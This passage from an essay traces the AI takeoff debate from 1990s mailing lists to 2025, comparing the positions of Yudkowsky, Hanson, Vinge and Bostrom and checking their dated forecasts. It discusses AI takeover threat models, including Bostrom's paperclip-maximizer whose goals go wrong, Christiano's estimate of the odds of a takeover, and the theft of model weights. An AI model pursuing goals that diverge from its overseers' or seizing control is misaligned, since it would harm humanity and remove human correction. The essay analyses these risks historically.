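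A list of conditions can easily produce such a low number. If five conditions were independent and each had a 40% chance, all five would hold only 1% of the time. But these conditions aren't independent, because an AI good enough to outdo the rest of the world at research might well also be good at running an organization and hiding its intentions.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply, traces Hanson's argument to the table in his growth-modes paper and asks what justifies extending the trend. It argues that someone predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction should reason from what such a bomb does, not from trends. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Hanson's comparisons in 1998. The objection is good if somebody has a reliable causal model, as physicists do for bombs, but nobody has one for an AI that improves itself.

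Hanson has long preferred to wait for better information. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to devote much effort to AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. But he takes fast job losses seriously enough to have designed insurance against them, in Overcoming Bias' *Robots took most jobs insurance*. A seller would split a broad fund of stocks and bonds into two claims, one that pays if most jobs vanish within a few years and one that pays if they don't. Workers would buy the first. If investors gave the event a 5% chance, a claim on a dollar's worth of the fund would cost a worker roughly five cents. In 2000 Hanson had asked the Extropians how to bet on a small chance of explosive growth, and this insurance is one way to do it.

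When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Hanson (2025) replied in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that their argument would count against any descendants whose values change, not only AIs. Some people had told him that AI differs because it would change faster, but he wasn't sure why he should care about clock time instead of the rate at which "key creatures" experience events. Finney had remarked in 1996 that people who all lived ten times faster would notice no acceleration. But Finney's example sped up everyone, and if the key creatures are machines, human beings would still live by clock time.

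Yudkowsky still expects AI to advance quickly from human level to far beyond it. In *The Problem*, a statement Yudkowsky helped write, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) call this quick advance likely once systems reach human-level generality. They would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were two decades away. Their best example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

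Go shows that nothing special happens at the human level, as Yudkowsky argued in 1998. It is weaker evidence about speed, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the physical world. Chess programs, by contrast, took decades to pass through the human range.

### Descent and resemblance

Most of the documented links between the 1990s debate and the present one come from a few people who have stayed in the debate throughout. When a newcomer holds a position from the 1990s, there is often no evidence that they took it from the earlier debate.

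| 1990s position | Holder then | Later form | Later holders | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that rewrites itself will shoot past human level | Yudkowsky | Local hard takeoff, or "foom" | Yudkowsky; Bensinger and colleagues | Documented: the same author throughout |
| Machines speed up the research that improves machines | Yudkowsky, Moravec | Software-only singularity | Kokotajlo, Patel | Partial: Yudkowsky reused it in 2008, but current versions start from data on AI research |
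| Progress needs many small insights, and the whole economy improves together | Hanson | Rejection of a local takeoff | Hanson | Documented: the 2008 debate includes his 1999 essay |
| Competitors act as soon as a project pays | Hanson | Worse AI comes first and already changes the world | Christiano | Resemblance |
| The economy jumps to faster growth modes | Hanson | Explosive growth | Hanson, Roodman | Documented: Roodman rechecked Hanson's data |
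| A Surge, held back by slow organizations | More | AI as normal technology | More, Narayanan | Documented for More, resemblance for Narayanan |
| One power will gain lasting control | Bostrom | Decisive strategic advantage | Bostrom | Documented: the same author |
| A soft takeoff would be safer | Vinge | Calls to slow down before or during a takeoff | Christiano | Resemblance |
| Software improves only with the logarithm of hardware | Vinge | Intelligence "fizzle" | Yudkowsky describes it but doesn't hold it | Resemblance |

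### From a hope to a danger

Yudkowsky's technical forecast changed less than his opinion of it. In the 1990s he wanted the singularity as soon as possible and argued that it was good and close to inevitable. Vinge replied in 1998 that he felt like shouting "Yes, yes!" but warned that many of the most successful ideologies had claimed to be both good and inevitable, whether or not those claims were true.

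Yudkowsky later explained that he had assumed any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. On that assumption, a faster takeoff brings the benefits sooner. He abandoned the assumption in the early 2000s. By 2013 he was writing that a hard takeoff is neither good nor bad in itself, because the result depends on the AI's goals. By 2025 he expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current methods.

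Bostrom moved in the same direction. In 1998 he could imagine a superintelligence devoted to park benches, but could not imagine why anyone would build one. In 2003 he described a machine built to make paperclips that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, a scenario that requires only a careless choice of goal.

If an AI's goals can go wrong, the speed of takeoff matters because it determines how many mistakes people can correct. If each round of testing and repair takes three months, a ten-year takeoff allows forty rounds, a six-month takeoff allows two, and a one-week takeoff allows none. Hanson accepts this reasoning and considers a decade plenty of time for ordinary testing. He is less alarmed than Yudkowsky because he expects a slower takeoff, though he also thinks AI goals are less likely to diverge.

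In 1998, Vinge already hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be safer, and his arms-race scenario closely resembles Christiano's current worry. Christiano told Patel that laboratories couldn't safely slow down during an intelligence explosion, because somebody might steal their models or methods and carry on. He wants them to pause work on algorithms until they can protect what they have. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%.

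### From insight to training

Expectations about what would drive the takeoff changed too. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought he, or someone like him, could design a mind by understanding how minds work. In a 2011 in-person debate with Hanson, he still described his scenario using someone else's phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". Developers instead built today's systems by training very large neural networks with huge amounts of data and computing power.

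Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to improve itself by editing its own code. A trained network would be harder to improve this way because it contains billions of numbers that neither people nor the network can easily read. An AI system can still speed up research by running experiments on new training methods, but most of the benefit goes to its successor. Each round of improvement then includes some training time, which a program editing itself would avoid.

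The first system to automate AI research will also probably belong to a company with thousands of employees and enormous data centers, rather than being built in a basement. That is much closer to the large group that Sandberg thought continuing progress would need. But such a company already owns the hardware that a seed AI would have had to buy or steal. A trained model is also a file, so a thief can copy in a day what took months to produce. Under Hanson's 2008 list, this would be an information leak, which reduces the winner's lead.

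Hanson doubted in 2023 that a better language model would be enough to set off a foom. He wrote that it would also need to be very good at designing and testing new system architectures, and that even this wouldn't guarantee success. The debate has since moved to that ability. In a software-only singularity the stock of chips is fixed, so all progress has to come from better ideas. Insight drives progress, as it did for Yudkowsky, but it would have to come from a large number of machines.

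### The dated forecasts in December 2026

Many of the people in the 1998 discussion gave dates or conditions that we can now check.

| Forecast | Made in | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 1993 | 2023 | Missed |
| Vinge: surprised if it comes before 2005 or after 2030 | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Right about 2005, with four years left |
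| Yudkowsky: history might end | 1996 | 2025 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: target for the singularity | 1998 | 2005 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: a transhuman AI in five years, given a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project | 1998 | None | Untested, because he never had the resources |
| Broderick: the Spike | 1998 | About 2050, perhaps 2020 | Early date missed, main date open |
| Bostrom: superintelligence in the first third of the century | 1998 | About 2033 | Open |
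| Hanson: the economy doubles every one to two years | 1998 | About 2025 | Missed |
| Hanson: a faster growth mode "within the next 50 years or so" | 1998 | About 2048 | Open |
| Hanson: a possible singularity from rising investment | 1998 | About 2150 | Open, but the trend behind it has failed |

Vinge's main forecast window has held up best. The date he missed comes from the opening of the same 1993 talk, and he could have argued that it was nearly right, since the methods behind today's systems existed by 2023. If Patel is right about 2030, Vinge will have made a correct forecast 37 years in advance. If full automation comes in 2040, Erdil's median, Vinge will have been about ten years too early.

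Yudkowsky's five-year project is harder to judge. In 2008, supercomputers passed a thousand trillion operations a second, a common estimate for the brain. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each now spend more on capital in a year than the Manhattan Project's total cost of about $30 billion in today's money. Others have therefore had the resources he asked for since the early 2020s at the latest, so the five years end around 2027. Success by then would support his general claim that the resources of the time were enough, but not his belief that he could have done it in 1998. He had said that with less computing power than a brain, he would need about ten years and a substantial fraction of the Internet as it then was.

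The arrival dates don't test how fast a takeoff would be, because superintelligence could come in 2029 and still take decades to change the world. Hanson's growth-mode forecast does include a speed, since it requires the world economy's doubling time to fall from more than twenty years to four years or less by about 2048.
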